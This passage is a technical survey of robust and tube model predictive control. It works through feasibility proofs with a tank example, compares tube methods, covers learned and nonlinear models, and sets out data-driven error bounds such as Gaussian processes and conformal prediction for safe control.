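The proof reuses the rest of the old plan, as it does with an exact model, and the tube makes this possible despite the model error. Suppose the controller has a plan that meets all these conditions, with actions v(0), …, v(N−1) and states z(0), …, z(N).

1. The controller orders u = v(0) − K(x − z(0)). The present deviation is in E, so the next one is too, whatever error from W occurs. The next measured state therefore lies within the tube around z(1).
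2. Drop v(0) and start the new plan at z(1), which step 1 makes an allowed starting state. The remaining actions v(1), …, v(N−1) lead through z(2), …, z(N), just as in the old plan. These states and actions already meet the tightened limits.
3. The old plan ended at z(N) in the terminal set. Append the terminal controller's action there. It meets the tightened action limit and keeps the planned state in X_f.
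4. The result is a complete N-step plan that meets every condition.

The same argument applies at every later step, so if a feasible plan exists at the start, one exists at every step after it. The real state is always a planned state plus a deviation in E, and the limits are tightened by exactly enough to allow for that deviation, so the plant's state never leaves X. The error w affects only step 1, after which the new plan is the same for every value of w.

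Suppose the tank's level is 2 and the horizon is two steps. The controller plans actions of −0.8 and −0.6, with planned levels of 2, 1.2 and 0.6. A push of −0.2 takes the level to 1.0 instead of 1.2. The new plan can still start at 1.2, because that is within 0.4 of the measured level, and use the actions −0.6 and 0. The controller would then apply −0.6 plus a correction of 0.1, and the next level would be between 0.3 and 0.7.

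*A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control* (Raković and Mayne, 2005) also uses this plan to prove stability. The plan's cost is lower than the old plan's by at least the stage cost of the step just taken, so the planned state converges exponentially to the target. The real state converges to the set E around the target and then stays there. Once it is inside, the best plan is to stay at the target with v = 0, and only the correction still acts.

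A variant starts every plan at the measured state, where the deviation is zero, and tightens the limit at step k only by E(k). In the tank, the planned levels must then be at least 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35 after one, two and three steps. The first action may use the pump's full range, the second 0.9 and the third 0.85. The proof has to change because an error w now shifts the start of the new plan. With the corrections, the shift at step k of the new plan is 0.5ᵏw. The old plan met a limit that was stricter by 0.5ᵏ × 0.2 at the same moment, so it left enough room for this shift. The drawback is that the terminal set must be robustly invariant for the real plant, while standard tube MPC only requires the planned system to stay in it.

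### How much room the errors take

The correction K determines how wide the tube is. With K = 0, the tank's deviation band widens by 0.2 on each side at every step. If the level must stay between 0 and 3, no eight-step plan can satisfy the tightened limits, because the band reaches 1.6 on each side by the eighth step. With K = 0.5, the planned level may lie anywhere between 0.4 and 2.6 for any horizon. The forecast with K = 0 is too pessimistic because it omits the corrections the controller will make after measuring again. Richards notes that such open-loop forecasts can leave a very small set of feasible starting states, particularly if the plant is unstable.

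For any K between 0 and 1 and any error bound w̄, the tank's deviation stays within w̄/K. The corrections can be as large as K times that, which is w̄. This leaves 1 − w̄ for planned actions whatever the value of K. K = 1 gives the narrowest tube, which is ±0.2 for w̄ = 0.2.

If |w| ≤ 1, the corrections may need the pump's entire range, so v must be 0. The guarantee then holds only for a plan that keeps the level constant, at least 2 above the limit if K = 0.5. If the error can exceed 1, a steady error in one direction can be stronger than the pump, and no controller can guarantee that the level stays within the limit.

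In plants with several state variables, a correction that narrows the tube in one direction may widen it in another or use more of the action range. Raković and Mayne choose the correction by solving a linear programme that weighs lost state range against lost action range. They require it to remove the effect of every disturbance completely after a fixed number of steps. This makes E a finite sum that can be computed exactly, whereas repeating the formula for E(k) may approach E without reaching it.

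The paper's example is a double integrator, a system whose two states behave like a position and a speed. The disturbance is at most 0.5 in each component, and the limits are x₁ ≤ 1.85, x₂ ≤ 2 and |u| ≤ 2.4. The deviation, calculated from the correction the paper publishes, reaches up to 0.925 in x₁ and 1.0 in x₂, so the tube takes up half the distance between the target and each state limit. Corrections use up to 0.88 of the 2.4 allowed for |u|, which leaves 1.52 for the plan. The controller still solves a standard quadratic programme online, only marginally more complex than the one in nominal MPC.

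The tube can also be much larger than the plant requires. If the tank model's only error is in the pump's strength, so that w = θu with |θ| ≤ 1, the additive bound is |w| ≤ 1 and the tube leaves the controller no room to act. Yet nominal MPC brings the level to its target for every θ between −1 and 7/3. The tube is this large because the additive bound allows an error of size 1 at any moment, even when the pump is off and the error is zero.

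### Four ways to plan for future corrections

In principle, the controller could use min-max planning, which chooses the plan with the lowest cost under the worst possible errors. The full version optimises over rules that respond to each future measurement, rather than over fixed actions. Mayne (2015), in *Robust and Stochastic MPC*, writes that optimising over arbitrary rules is obviously too complex, so researchers restrict them to a family with a limited number of parameters. Listing the extreme errors doesn't solve the problem either. With two extreme values per step, a ten-step horizon has 1,024 error sequences, and with two independent error components it has about a million.

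Tube MPC restricts the rules to a planned action plus one fixed correction. Choosing a different K for every future step as well would make the optimisation non-convex, so a solver could get stuck at a plan that is not the best. Disturbance feedback avoids this by writing each future action as a planned value plus a weighted sum of the errors that will have occurred by then. The controller optimises the weights together with the plan. Richards points out that this is equivalent to optimising linear feedback but gives a convex problem. A ten-step horizon requires 45 weight matrices, so the computation can still be heavy.

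Tubes that change size are a compromise in which the cross-section keeps its shape, but the optimiser can scale and shift it at each step.

| Method | What the controller optimises online | Conservatism | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max over all rules | A response to every possible measurement | Lowest | Usually prohibitive |
| Fixed tube | The planned path | Often high | Close to nominal MPC |
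| Tube of changing size | The path and the tube's size at each step | Lower | From close to nominal MPC to far above it |
| Jointly optimised feedback | The path and all corrections | Lower still | High without a specialised solver |

Sieber, Didier and Zeilinger compared such methods in *Computationally Efficient System Level Tube-MPC for Uncertain Systems* (2024), using a double integrator with uncertain coefficients and an additive disturbance. They computed the largest set of states from which some controller could keep the system within its limits forever, and measured how much of that set each method covered. Their method and the earlier one it builds on both optimise the feedback jointly with the plan. These two covered more of the set than the six alternatives did, especially when the uncertainty was large.

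With a horizon of ten steps, their method took 99.5 milliseconds on average. Methods with a tube of changing size took from 6.4 to 1,959 milliseconds, so the type of tube alone does not determine the computing time.

Uncertain coefficients are harder to handle than an additive disturbance because the error depends on the plan. A larger planned action causes a larger error, as with the pump, so the tube has to be wide enough for it. Sieber and colleagues let the optimiser choose the disturbance set together with the path and the feedback, under constraints that make the set large enough for the chosen plan.

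They tested this in simulation on a six-state model of a vertical-takeoff aircraft, with errors of up to 5 percent in two coefficients and wind gusts of up to 2 metres per second. Solving the full problem took a median of 720 milliseconds. They then split the work into two processes, one that updated the tubes every tenth step and another that replanned the path at every step in a median of 17 milliseconds. With this split, the average value of the objective that the controller minimises rose by about 8 percent. The controller stores the previous tubes, shifted by one step, as a fallback so that a feasible plan remains available between updates.

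### Nonlinear and learned models

The simplest way to use a nonlinear learned model is to leave it out of the constraints. Richards describes a controller that makes two predictions for each plan. It uses a fixed linear model with a tube to check the limits and a learned model to estimate performance. The bound W must cover everything the linear model misses at all permitted states and actions. Recursive feasibility then doesn't depend on the learned model, so engineers can retrain it at any time. A bad update can make the plan perform worse without making it unsafe. However, a better learned model doesn't narrow the tube unless W also shrinks, and if the plant is strongly nonlinear, W may be too large to leave a usable plan.

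Using the nonlinear model in the constraints requires a tube for nonlinear dynamics. One can build this tube from the Lipschitz constant L with the error growth formula from the previous section, but this method ignores future corrections and makes the tube very wide over long horizons.

Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues, in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems*, replace L with a contraction factor ρ below 1. They assume that, when no new errors occur, some feedback can shrink the distance between the plant and any permitted planned path to at most ρ times its previous value in each step. If ρ = 0.9, the tube never exceeds ten times the largest one-step error. The controller needs only ρ and a few other numbers that describe how strongly deviations affect the limits. It doesn't have to apply the feedback or have a formula for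 it.

A single additional variable s describes the size of the tube:

> s(k+1) = ρs(k) + w̄(k), with s(0) = 0,

where w̄(k) is a bound on the error near the planned state and action. For the pump with |θ| ≤ 0.2 and K = 0.5, the bound is 0.2|v| + 0.1s, which gives s(k+1) = 0.6s(k) + 0.2|v(k)|. Suppose the controller lowers the tank from 3 with actions of −0.9, −0.9 and −0.6 and then leaves the pump at rest. The tube grows to 0.18 and then 0.29, stays at 0.29 for one more step and shrinks by 40 percent in each step after that. The plan may therefore come as close to the limit as needed, provided it approaches slowly. A fixed tube would keep it 0.4 away forever.

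The proof uses the same shifted plan as before. After each step, the tube around the new candidate plan lies inside the old tube, because the first error has already occurred and the tube no longer has to allow for it. This requires the error bound over a region to be at least as large as the bound over any smaller region inside it. Köhler and colleagues allow the error to be large at some permitted states, because the optimiser rejects plans that go where it exceeds a certain size. This is useful for a learned model that is accurate in some regions and poor in others, provided that the bound w̄ is correct in both.

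*Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger, 2025) optimises the corrections for a nonlinear model online. The controller plans a path with the nonlinear model and approximates the dynamics around it with a linear model that changes from step to step. The approximation error grows with the square of the distance from the path, so halving the tube's width quarters the error. But the width also depends on the error, so the optimiser jointly chooses the path, the corrections and the permitted distance from the path at each step.

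Replanning is harder with a nonlinear model than with a linear one, because starting a new path at the measured state would change the linear approximation along the path, and the old tube would no longer guarantee that the plan is safe. Leeman and colleagues let the nonlinear path start somewhere other than the measured state and track the difference with a separate variable that follows the linear approximation. The controller can then always use the rest of the old path, with the same approximation, as a candidate plan. With a suitable terminal set, they prove recursive feasibility, constraint satisfaction and ISS.

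A general solver took more than five seconds to solve this problem for a cart with a pole, over a thousand times as long as their specialised solver. In a simulated rocket landing with 17 state variables, each control step took about 20 milliseconds, well within the 50 available. The rocket stayed within all its limits, while an MPC with soft constraints violated some of them considerably.

However, the theorem does not cover this landing. To avoid designing a terminal set for the rocket, Leeman and colleagues left out the terminal constraints, the approximation error and the variable that carries the difference, and they ran only one solver iteration per step. They applied the complete method to the cart, but estimated the curvature of the dynamics by sampling. The largest sampled value can be smaller than the true maximum, which would make the tube too narrow. Both demonstrations show that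 the controller is fast enough and worked in simulation, but they do not prove that the guarantee holds for those systems.

### Models that predict many steps at once

All these tubes come from applying a one-step model repeatedly. A multi-step model instead has a separate predictor for each number of steps ahead. The four-step predictor, for example, takes the current state and four actions and returns the state after the fourth, with its own error bound. This can be more accurate for learned models because errors do not build up from step to step.

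*Robust Multi-step Model Predictive Control with Guaranteed Stability* (Steffen and Cannon, 2026) explains that separate predictors break the usual proof of recursive feasibility. With a one-step model, a new measurement can only narrow the range of predicted states, but separately fitted predictors may disagree. Suppose the tank's two-step predictor has an error bound of 0.3 and its one-step predictor a bound of 0.25. The controller plans for a level of 0.3 after two steps, so the real level will be between 0 and 0.6, which is acceptable. Then an error of −0.2 occurs. The correction removes half of it, and the one-step predictor now gives 0.2, with a range from −0.05 to 0.45. The same plan now fails the check because this range extends below the earlier one.

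The tank is as safe as before, because both bounds are valid and the earlier one still rules out a level below zero. Steffen and Cannon therefore let the controller use a longer prediction from an earlier measurement wherever a new prediction violates a limit. The longer prediction accounts for the actions already carried out, and it is certain to meet the limit if the controller follows the remaining actions of the old plan.

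This does not work for the last step of the new plan, because no earlier prediction reached that far. If the plan does not end in the terminal set, the controller shortens the horizon by at most one step and lengthens it again when it can. Steffen and Cannon prove that a feasible plan then always exists, that the plant stays within its limits, and that the long-run average cost remains below a known bound. A shorter horizon can make the result less efficient.

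They tested the method on a nonlinear system with two state variables and a ten-step horizon. To create a conflict, they doubled the error bounds of the three-step and four-step predictors. The problem then had a solution at the first step but would have had none at the next two without substitution. Substitution restored feasibility both times and was not needed after that.

The predictors in this test came from repeatedly applying a known one-step model, so the test shows how the algorithm works but not how well learned predictors perform. The theorem also needs a valid error bound for every predictor, at every permitted state and for every permitted action sequence. Longer sequences have many more combinations, and Steffen and Cannon note that a bound estimated from a finite sample of errors holds only with a certain confidence.

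### Carrying out several steps before replanning

A controller may replan less often because the optimisation is slow or computing power is limited. The effect on the constraints depends on whether it still measures the state between replans. In tube MPC, the correction −K(x − z) needs only a measurement and a multiplication. If the controller applies this correction at each of five steps of a plan, the tank's deviation still stays within 0.4 and the guarantee is unchanged. Richards mentions the planned correction as a valid fallback when there is no time to solve the next problem.

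If the controller does not measure between plans, the deviation grows as it does with K = 0. In the tank, it can reach 0.2M after M steps, so replanning every ten steps requires a distance of 2 from the limit. In an unstable plant, the required distance grows much faster with M.

*Safe Adaptive-Sampling Control via Robust M-Step Hold Model Predictive Control* (Schutz, Vallon and Borrelli, 2026) presents a controller for this case that measures the state and replans every M steps, holding the action constant in between. The optimiser tightens the limits at each intermediate step by the error that can have built up since the last measurement. After M steps, the state must lie in a set from which further held actions can bring it safely to the terminal set. The terminal set needs a weaker form of invariance, in which the state may leave the set between measurements but must return by the next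 one and never break a limit. Schutz and colleagues prove that a feasible plan then exists at every replanning time and that the plant meets its limits at every step, including those between measurements.

Schutz and colleagues simulated a car that has to stay between 5 and 100 metres behind another. The leading car's acceleration is unknown but lies between −4 and 4 metres per second squared. Over one step of 0.1 seconds, its position can differ by at most 2 centimetres from where it would be at constant speed. Over ten steps, its position can differ by up to 2 metres and its speed by up to 4 metres per second. They compared controllers that replanned every one, five and ten steps. Those that replanned less often kept a larger distance, and all three stopped safely when the leading car braked fully.

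The controller can also change the interval during operation. If it uses the largest possible terminal sets, it can always switch at a replanning time from M to a factor of M, for example from ten steps to five, because any state that is safe with replanning every ten steps is also safe with replanning every five. Before switching to a longer interval, the controller must check that a feasible plan with that interval exists from the current state. If none exists, it must first steer the plant to a suitable state, for example by dropping further back from the car in front.

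## Getting the error bound from data

Tube MPC starts from a set W that contains every possible model error, but a learned model does not come with such a set. Data alone cannot provide one, because an unrestricted function could take any value between two measured points. Every method therefore also assumes something about the plant, the noise or how the data were generated.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What must be true |
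|---|---|---|---|
| Set-membership estimation | Data, a noise bound and a list of functions | Every model that fits the data | The noise stays within its bound, and the plant is a combination of the listed functions |
| Gaussian process | Data, a kernel and a bound on the function norm | An error bound at every state, with a stated probability | The unknown function suits the kernel and respects the norm bound |
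| Lipschitz bound | Errors at sampled points and limits on steepness | An error bound that grows with distance from the samples | The plant is no steeper than assumed |
| Conformal prediction | Errors of any predictor on fresh calibration runs | An error size with a stated coverage | Calibration runs and future runs are exchangeable |

### Set-membership estimation

Set-membership estimation keeps every model that could have produced the data. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Robust MPC for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Set-Membership Learning*, apply it to plants of the form

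> x⁺ = A Z(x) + Bu + d, with |d| ≤ d̄,

where Z(x) is a list of known functions of the state, such as x, x² and sin x, and the matrices A and B are unknown. Each measured step rules out the pairs (A, B) that would have needed a disturbance larger than d̄. After N steps, the remaining set is

> S = {(A, B) : |x(k+1) − A Z(x(k)) − B u(k)| ≤ d̄ for k = 0, …, N−1}.

Suppose the storage tank follows x⁺ = x + bu + d, with unknown pump strength b and |d| ≤ 0.1. Setting u = −1 lowers the level by 0.8, so b lies between 0.7 and 0.9. Setting u = −1 again lowers it by 0.85, so b lies between 0.75 and 0.95. Together, these measurements put b between 0.75 and 0.9. A model with b = 0.825 therefore has an error of at most 0.075|u| + 0.1, which a robust controller can use directly. If the input were only −0.2 and the level fell by 0.1, b could be anywhere between 0 and 1, because the disturbance can be as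 large as the pump's effect.

The estimate of b is reliable only if the assumed noise bound is large enough. If the engineer assumes |d| ≤ 0.02, the first two measurements give ranges for b that do not overlap, which shows that the bound is too small. With |d| ≤ 0.03, the ranges overlap between 0.82 and 0.83. If the pump's true strength is 0.8, this estimate looks precise but excludes the true value, and a controller built on it has no valid guarantee.

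At each step, Wei and colleagues' controller chooses a feedback law that minimises an upper bound on the worst cost over all models in S. They prove recursive feasibility, constraint satisfaction and stability. The list Z(x) must contain the right functions. They consider this realistic for mechanical and electrical systems, where the equations follow from physics but the parameters are hard to determine.

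### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process does not need such a list. It is a probability distribution over functions, in which a kernel k(x, x′) determines how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. Let g be the unknown part of the dynamics, and let y contain N noisy measurements of it. The process then gives a mean and a variance at every input:

> μ(x) = k_N(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y
>
> s²(x) = k(x, x) − k_N(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k_N(x)

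Here k_N(x) contains the kernel values between x and the measured inputs, K contains those among the measured inputs, and σ² is the noise variance that the user enters. The mean serves as the learned model. Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, use the following bound, written here for σ ≤ 1:

> With probability at least 1 − p, |g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β s(x) for all permitted x and every N, where
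>
> β = B + (R/σ) √(ln det(K/σ² + I) + 2 ln(1/p)).

R bounds the spread of the noise. B bounds g's function norm, which measures how large and irregular g is relative to the kernel.

With a single measurement, k(x, x) = 1 and σ = 0.1, a commonly used kernel gives s = 0.10 at the measured input, 0.80 at a distance of one length scale (the distance over which the function typically changes) and 1.00 at three length scales. For B = 1, R = 0.1 and p = 0.01, β is about 4.7, so the error bound is 0.47 at the measured input and 4.7 far away. With this kernel, a function of norm 1 never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so far from the data the error bound is looser than the limit already implied by assuming B = 1.

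In practice nobody knows B. A review of the field, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025), notes that such bounds usually depend on unknown quantities and that users typically choose β by rule of thumb. Dubied and colleagues set β to 3 in their simulation, and Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues set it to 2 in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019). For a normal distribution, a β of 3 covers about 99.7 percent at one input and a β of 2 about 95 percent, but the theorem needs a bound that holds at all inputs at once. In the example above, the noise term alone contributes 3.7 to β, more than either value. The simulations therefore show how the controllers behave with a plausible bound, but they don't establish the stated probability.

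When data come from a running controller, past noise affects which state is measured next, because noise changes the plant's state and the controller reacts. Mazare and Ramezani (2026), in *Projection-Regularized Indirect Data-Driven Predictive Control*, point out that this violates the independence that classical bounds assume. For linear systems, they derive a bound that allows this dependence and holds at all times simultaneously. The Gaussian process bound above also allows it, because it requires only that each new noise value be unpredictable from the past.

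### Lipschitz bounds for neural networks

A neural network gives a prediction without an uncertainty estimate, but one can limit its error between sampled points if neither the plant nor the network changes too quickly. Let L_f and L_n be their Lipschitz constants, now with respect to the combined state and action z, and let e_i be the measured error at the sample z_i. Moving from z_i to z changes the plant's response by at most L_f|z − z_i| and the prediction by at most L_n|z − z_i|, so

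> |f(z) − f̂(z)| ≤ min over i of [e_i + (L_f + L_n)|z − z_i|].

If the measurements are noisy, e_i must include the noise bound.

For common activation functions with slopes of at most 1, the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices is an upper limit on L_n. Two layers with norms 3 and 4 give L_n ≤ 12, though the true value may be much smaller. L_f is harder to bound because it is a property of the plant. The steepest slope in the data gives only a lower limit on L_f, since there may be a steeper section between two samples.

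The method also needs dense data. Suppose L_f + L_n = 3 and the error at every sample is at most 0.01. With one input and samples 0.1 apart, the nearest sample is at most 0.05 away, so the bound is 0.01 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.16. Reducing the bound to 0.02 requires about 150 samples per unit of length. With six inputs, each with a range of 1, the same spacing requires about 11 trillion samples.

### Conformal prediction

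Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the plant's smoothness and works with any predictor. One collects K calibration examples that played no part in training and computes a score for each, such as the size R of the prediction error. The bound is

> C = the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest of R(1), …, R(K),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and it satisfies P(R(new) ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ. The proof needs only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the examples has no influence on their joint distribution. This holds, for instance, if all examples are independent draws from the same source. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 scores. With 999 calibration examples and δ = 0.01, C is the 990th smallest score, and the new score exceeds it in at most 10 of the 1,000 possible ranks.

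A finite 99 percent bound requires at least 99 calibration examples. The 99 percent is an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage with a particular set can be lower. With exactly 99 examples and continuously distributed scores, about 14 percent of calibration sets produce a bound whose true coverage is below 98 percent. The bound also doesn't limit the size of the errors that exceed it.

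### From one step to a whole path

If errors are independent, 99 percent coverage per step falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, over 100 steps and to 0.004 percent over 1,000. Without independence, one can only add up the failure probabilities, and 1 percent per step adds up to 100 percent over 100 steps, which leaves no guarantee. Guaranteeing 99 percent coverage for the whole 100-step run this way requires 99.99 percent per step, for which conformal prediction needs at least 9,999 calibration examples.

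Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, avoid this by calibrating on whole runs. Their controller steers a vehicle among other moving agents, and the score of a run is

> R = max over t, τ and i of |Ŷ(τ|t, i) − Y(τ, i)| / s(τ|t, i),

where Ŷ(τ|t, i) is the position that the predictor forecasts at time t for agent i at time τ, Y is the actual position, and s is a fixed scaling that allows larger errors for more distant forecasts. Each run contributes only its worst scaled error. If R ≤ C, every forecast in the run is within C·s of the truth. A finite bound with 99 percent coverage for the whole run therefore needs only 99 calibration runs, but it is wider than a per-step bound.

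The same calculation applies when the vehicle makes many runs. If each run independently has a 99 percent chance of staying within its bounds, the chance that all 100 runs do so is again 37 percent. The probability that the Gaussian process bound holds does not fall with more runs, because its uncertainty concerns one fixed function. With probability 1 − p, the bound is correct at every state for the plant's entire operation.

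Even a bound that holds everywhere does not limit the path directly, because after one step the plant may be anywhere within a region around the predicted state. Koller and colleagues enclose this region in an ellipsoid and compute another ellipsoid for the next step. They approximate the dynamics by a straight-line model around the centre z̄ and allow for an error of

> β s(z̄) + ½ L′ l² + L_g l,

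where l is the largest distance from the centre, L′ limits how quickly the slope of the known part of the model changes, and L_g is the Lipschitz constant of the unknown part. The first term is the error at the centre, and the other two cover the rest of the region. A wider region allows a larger error, so the regions keep growing unless a correction counteracts this, as in a tube.

Calculations of this kind let the error take its worst value anew at every step, as if the plant's dynamics could change in between. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, instead draw complete functions from the Gaussian process and simulate the whole path with each one. If q is a lower limit on the probability that one draw is within ε of the true function everywhere, then

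> N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − q)

draws contain at least one such function with probability 1 − δ. (Half of δ is reserved for the chance that q itself is wrong.) For δ = 0.001 and q = 0.1, about 70 draws are enough. For q = one in a million, it takes 7.6 million, and q falls rapidly as ε shrinks.

Prajapat and colleagues place a ball around each simulated path to allow for ε and the noise, with a radius that grows according to the Lipschitz formula. Together, the balls contain the real path at all steps with probability 1 − δ. In a simulated lane change of 51 steps, 20 million draws gave a region narrow enough for the car to stay on the track. Koller and colleagues' earlier ellipsoid method produced an extremely large region within 14 steps and failed numerically over longer horizons. Both calculations are valid, so the difference is due entirely to how each method propagates the one-step uncertainty.

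### When the plan changes the data

Conformal prediction requires future runs to resemble the calibration runs, but the controller influences future runs. Suppose 95 percent of the calibration examples come from slow driving, with prediction errors of up to 0.2 metres, and 5 percent from fast driving, with errors between 0.5 and 1 metre. A 95 percent bound on the pooled data is about 0.2 metres. If this small bound leads the controller to always drive fast, every error will exceed the bound. An optimiser may even steer the system towards regions where the bound fails, which the next section covers.

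Recalibrating the error bound on data from the new controller does not guarantee that the bound will hold, because the new bound changes the plan, so the controller visits different states and people nearby react differently. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes this circular dependence for a car approaching pedestrians. When the uncertainty concerns a fixed plant, set-membership and Gaussian process bounds avoid the problem because they hold at every state and widen where data are scarce, but they depend on assumptions about the plant.

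One repair limits how much more often a situation may occur in operation than in the calibration data. Suppose this density ratio is at most Γ, and the error in any given situation has the same distribution as in calibration. A bound that fails with probability α on calibration data then fails with probability at most Γα in operation. With Γ = 5, a 99 percent guarantee requires calibration at 99.8 percent, which takes at least 499 examples. In the driving example, the share of fast driving rises from 5 to 100 percent, so Γ = 20 and the pooled bound gives no guarantee. If the controller enters a situation that is absent from the data, the ratio is infinite.

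If the exact ratio is known, weighting the calibration scores with it restores the coverage, as *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows. Without the exact ratio, one can use other weights, for example larger ones for calibration states close to the present state. If the new example has weight 1, a finite 99 percent bound needs calibration examples with a total weight of at least 99. A thousand distant examples with weight 0.05 each add up to only 50, so the bound becomes infinite and the planner must avoid that region. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) bounds the loss of coverage by a weighted sum of the differences between the old and new distributions. Its main theorem requires weights chosen before the data arrive, so it does not directly cover weights computed from measured distances.

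Wang and colleagues divide the possible inputs, each consisting of the present states and the planned actions, into regions and calibrate each region separately. Their predictor takes the car's planned actions into account, since a pedestrian may slow down for a fast car. Within a region, the controller may still choose different inputs from those in the data. They therefore assume that the distribution of errors changes by at most L_R times the distance between two inputs, measured in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event). For a region of diameter Δ, the bound is

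> C = the (1 − γ + L_R Δ)-quantile of the region's calibration errors,

which gives a coverage of at least 1 − γ in that region, provided that L_R Δ < γ. For example, with γ = 0.01 and L_R = 0.05, a region must have a diameter below 0.2. A diameter of 0.1 requires the 99.5 percent quantile, and hence at least 199 calibration examples in every region. With six inputs, halving the diameter multiplies the number of regions by 64.

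The error bound jumps when the plan moves into another region, so the planner fixes the bounds, optimises the plan, looks up the bounds for the new plan and repeats. If the new plan violates its own bounds, the planner returns the previous plan.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated crosswalk with one, five or nine pedestrians, a ten-step horizon and a coverage of 85 percent per step. With a linear model of the car, the region-wise method succeeded in 99.5 to 100 percent of runs. Adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts its bounds after observing errors, succeeded in 92.5 to 97 percent, and the car drove more slowly. With a nonlinear car model that included wind resistance, both methods succeeded in every run, and the car again drove faster with the region-wise method. In a separate test, raising L_R from zero reduced the collision rate from about 3.5 to 0.3 percent.

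These success rates are much higher than the guarantee. If failures were independent and the bound held with 85 percent probability at each step, there would be only a 20 percent chance that it held at all ten steps. Many errors that exceed their bound cause no collision, and replanning corrects others in time. The guarantee depends on L_R, which one must estimate or derive from physical limits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the error distribution can change sharply where a pedestrian switches from yielding to crossing.

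Rahaman and colleagues address changes in the surroundings, such as denser traffic. If the distribution of scores has shifted by at most r in a chosen measure of distance, they add a margin to C that depends on r. With the measure used in their experiments, the margin equals r, because no part of the score distribution moves further than that. To keep r small, they train a generative model to produce calibration scores for the current conditions, which it identifies from an observable quantity (in the experiments, the average sideways speed of the other vehicles).

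Rahaman and colleagues tested ten shifted environments in a simulated two-lane corridor. With a fixed calibration set, a controller that planned only once collided frequently. Replanning reduced collisions even where coverage fell below its target. The controllers with the extra margin reached the 90 percent target and had almost no collisions in any environment. The value of r came either directly from test data or from a theoretical bound on the generative model's error, which also required test data. For conditions without data, they propose pooling data from the most similar known conditions, so the guarantee depends on how similar those conditions are. They leave shifts caused by the vehicle's own behaviour to future work.

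### Updating the model during operation

New data should make a controller less cautious, but they can also leave it without a valid plan. Suppose the tank has a constant but unknown leak, and its level must not fall below 0. The leak is first estimated to be between 0 and 0.2 per step. From a level of 1.4, the controller plans two orders of −0.5, so in the worst case the level falls to 0.7 and then to 0. After the first step, the level is 0.7, and the estimate is updated to between 0.15 and 0.25. This range is narrower, but it includes values that the old one excluded. If the controller carries out the rest of its plan, the level could now fall to −0.05.

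The tank's pump could lower the level by less, but a car that has committed to a gap in traffic may have no such alternative. In either case, the standard proof of recursive feasibility fails because it assumes the rest of the old plan is valid.

If both estimates are valid, the leak lies in both ranges, so it is between 0.15 and 0.2. The old plan is valid again with this intersection. Set-membership estimation takes the intersection automatically, since new data can only remove models from S.

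Dubied and colleagues do the same with successive Gaussian processes. At every state they take the lowest of all upper limits and the highest of all lower limits. If ḡ is the function used for planning, its error bound is

> w(x) = max{min over i of [μ_i(x) + β_i s_i(x)] − ḡ(x), ḡ(x) − max over i of [μ_i(x) − β_i s_i(x)]},

where i runs over the stored models. For a fixed ḡ, this bound never grows when a model is added.

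Every new model also has a different mean. If the controller had to plan with the latest one, the predicted path would change and the old tube might no longer apply. The optimiser may therefore use any weighted combination of the stored means as ḡ. It can always choose the weights that reproduce the old function, so the old path remains available, with a tube no wider than before. With a suitable terminal set, this guarantees recursive feasibility and constraint satisfaction with probability 1 − p, provided that the dynamics contract under feedback and the slope of the unknown function stays within known limits.

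In a simulated quadrotor flight over a hill, the unknown function was the extra force the air exerts near the ground. The controller started with 52 measurements and learned in flight. It reached its terminal set 6 percent faster and with a 9 percent lower objective value than the same controller without updates. To keep computing time constant, it stored at most ten models and stopped adding data after 200 measurements. Dubied and colleagues took the slope limits from the true function, which would be unknown in a real application.

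Prajapat and colleagues restore feasibility by discarding functions instead of intersecting intervals. The controller samples its functions once, before operation, and every plan must satisfy the constraints for all the functions that remain. After each step, the controller simulates the rest of the old plan from the newly measured state under each remaining function, and discards any function whose new path differs from its old one by more than a calculated tolerance. A function within ε of the true function always passes this test. The tightened constraints already allow for shifts up to the tolerance, so the rest of the old plan, followed by a terminal action, is still valid for the functions that remain. The proof requires a terminal set that is invariant for all the sampled functions.

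Prajapat and colleagues estimated the probability q by counting how many draws fell close to the mean. This makes the method practical, but the guarantee does not cover the sampling error in q. In a pendulum simulation with a target probability of 99.9 percent, 70 functions were enough, and one optimisation took about 105 milliseconds.

### Exploring with a way back

An agent that learns by trying actions must enter states where its model is still poor. Koller and colleagues allow this only if the agent can return to a safe set, from which a backup controller never breaks a limit. They assume engineers already have both the set and the controller. In autonomous driving, the controller could be a simple one that keeps a car near the centre of its lane. Every plan must keep all its ellipsoids within the limits, and the last ellipsoid must lie inside the safe set.

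The controller carries out the first action, updates the Gaussian process and plans again. If it finds no valid plan, it follows the previous plan to its end and then switches to the backup controller. A model update cannot invalidate this fallback, because the old plan was safe for every function within the old bound, and with probability 1 − δ the true function lies within all the bounds at once. Koller and colleagues use this to prove that, with the same probability, the plant always stays within its limits.

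Koller and colleagues let the controller explore a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to keep it from falling over beyond a certain angle. The controller started with 25 measurements from the safe set. In each of 300 rounds, it chose the most uncertain combination of state and action from which it could still plan a way back to that set. In this experiment, the researchers could place the pendulum in any state.

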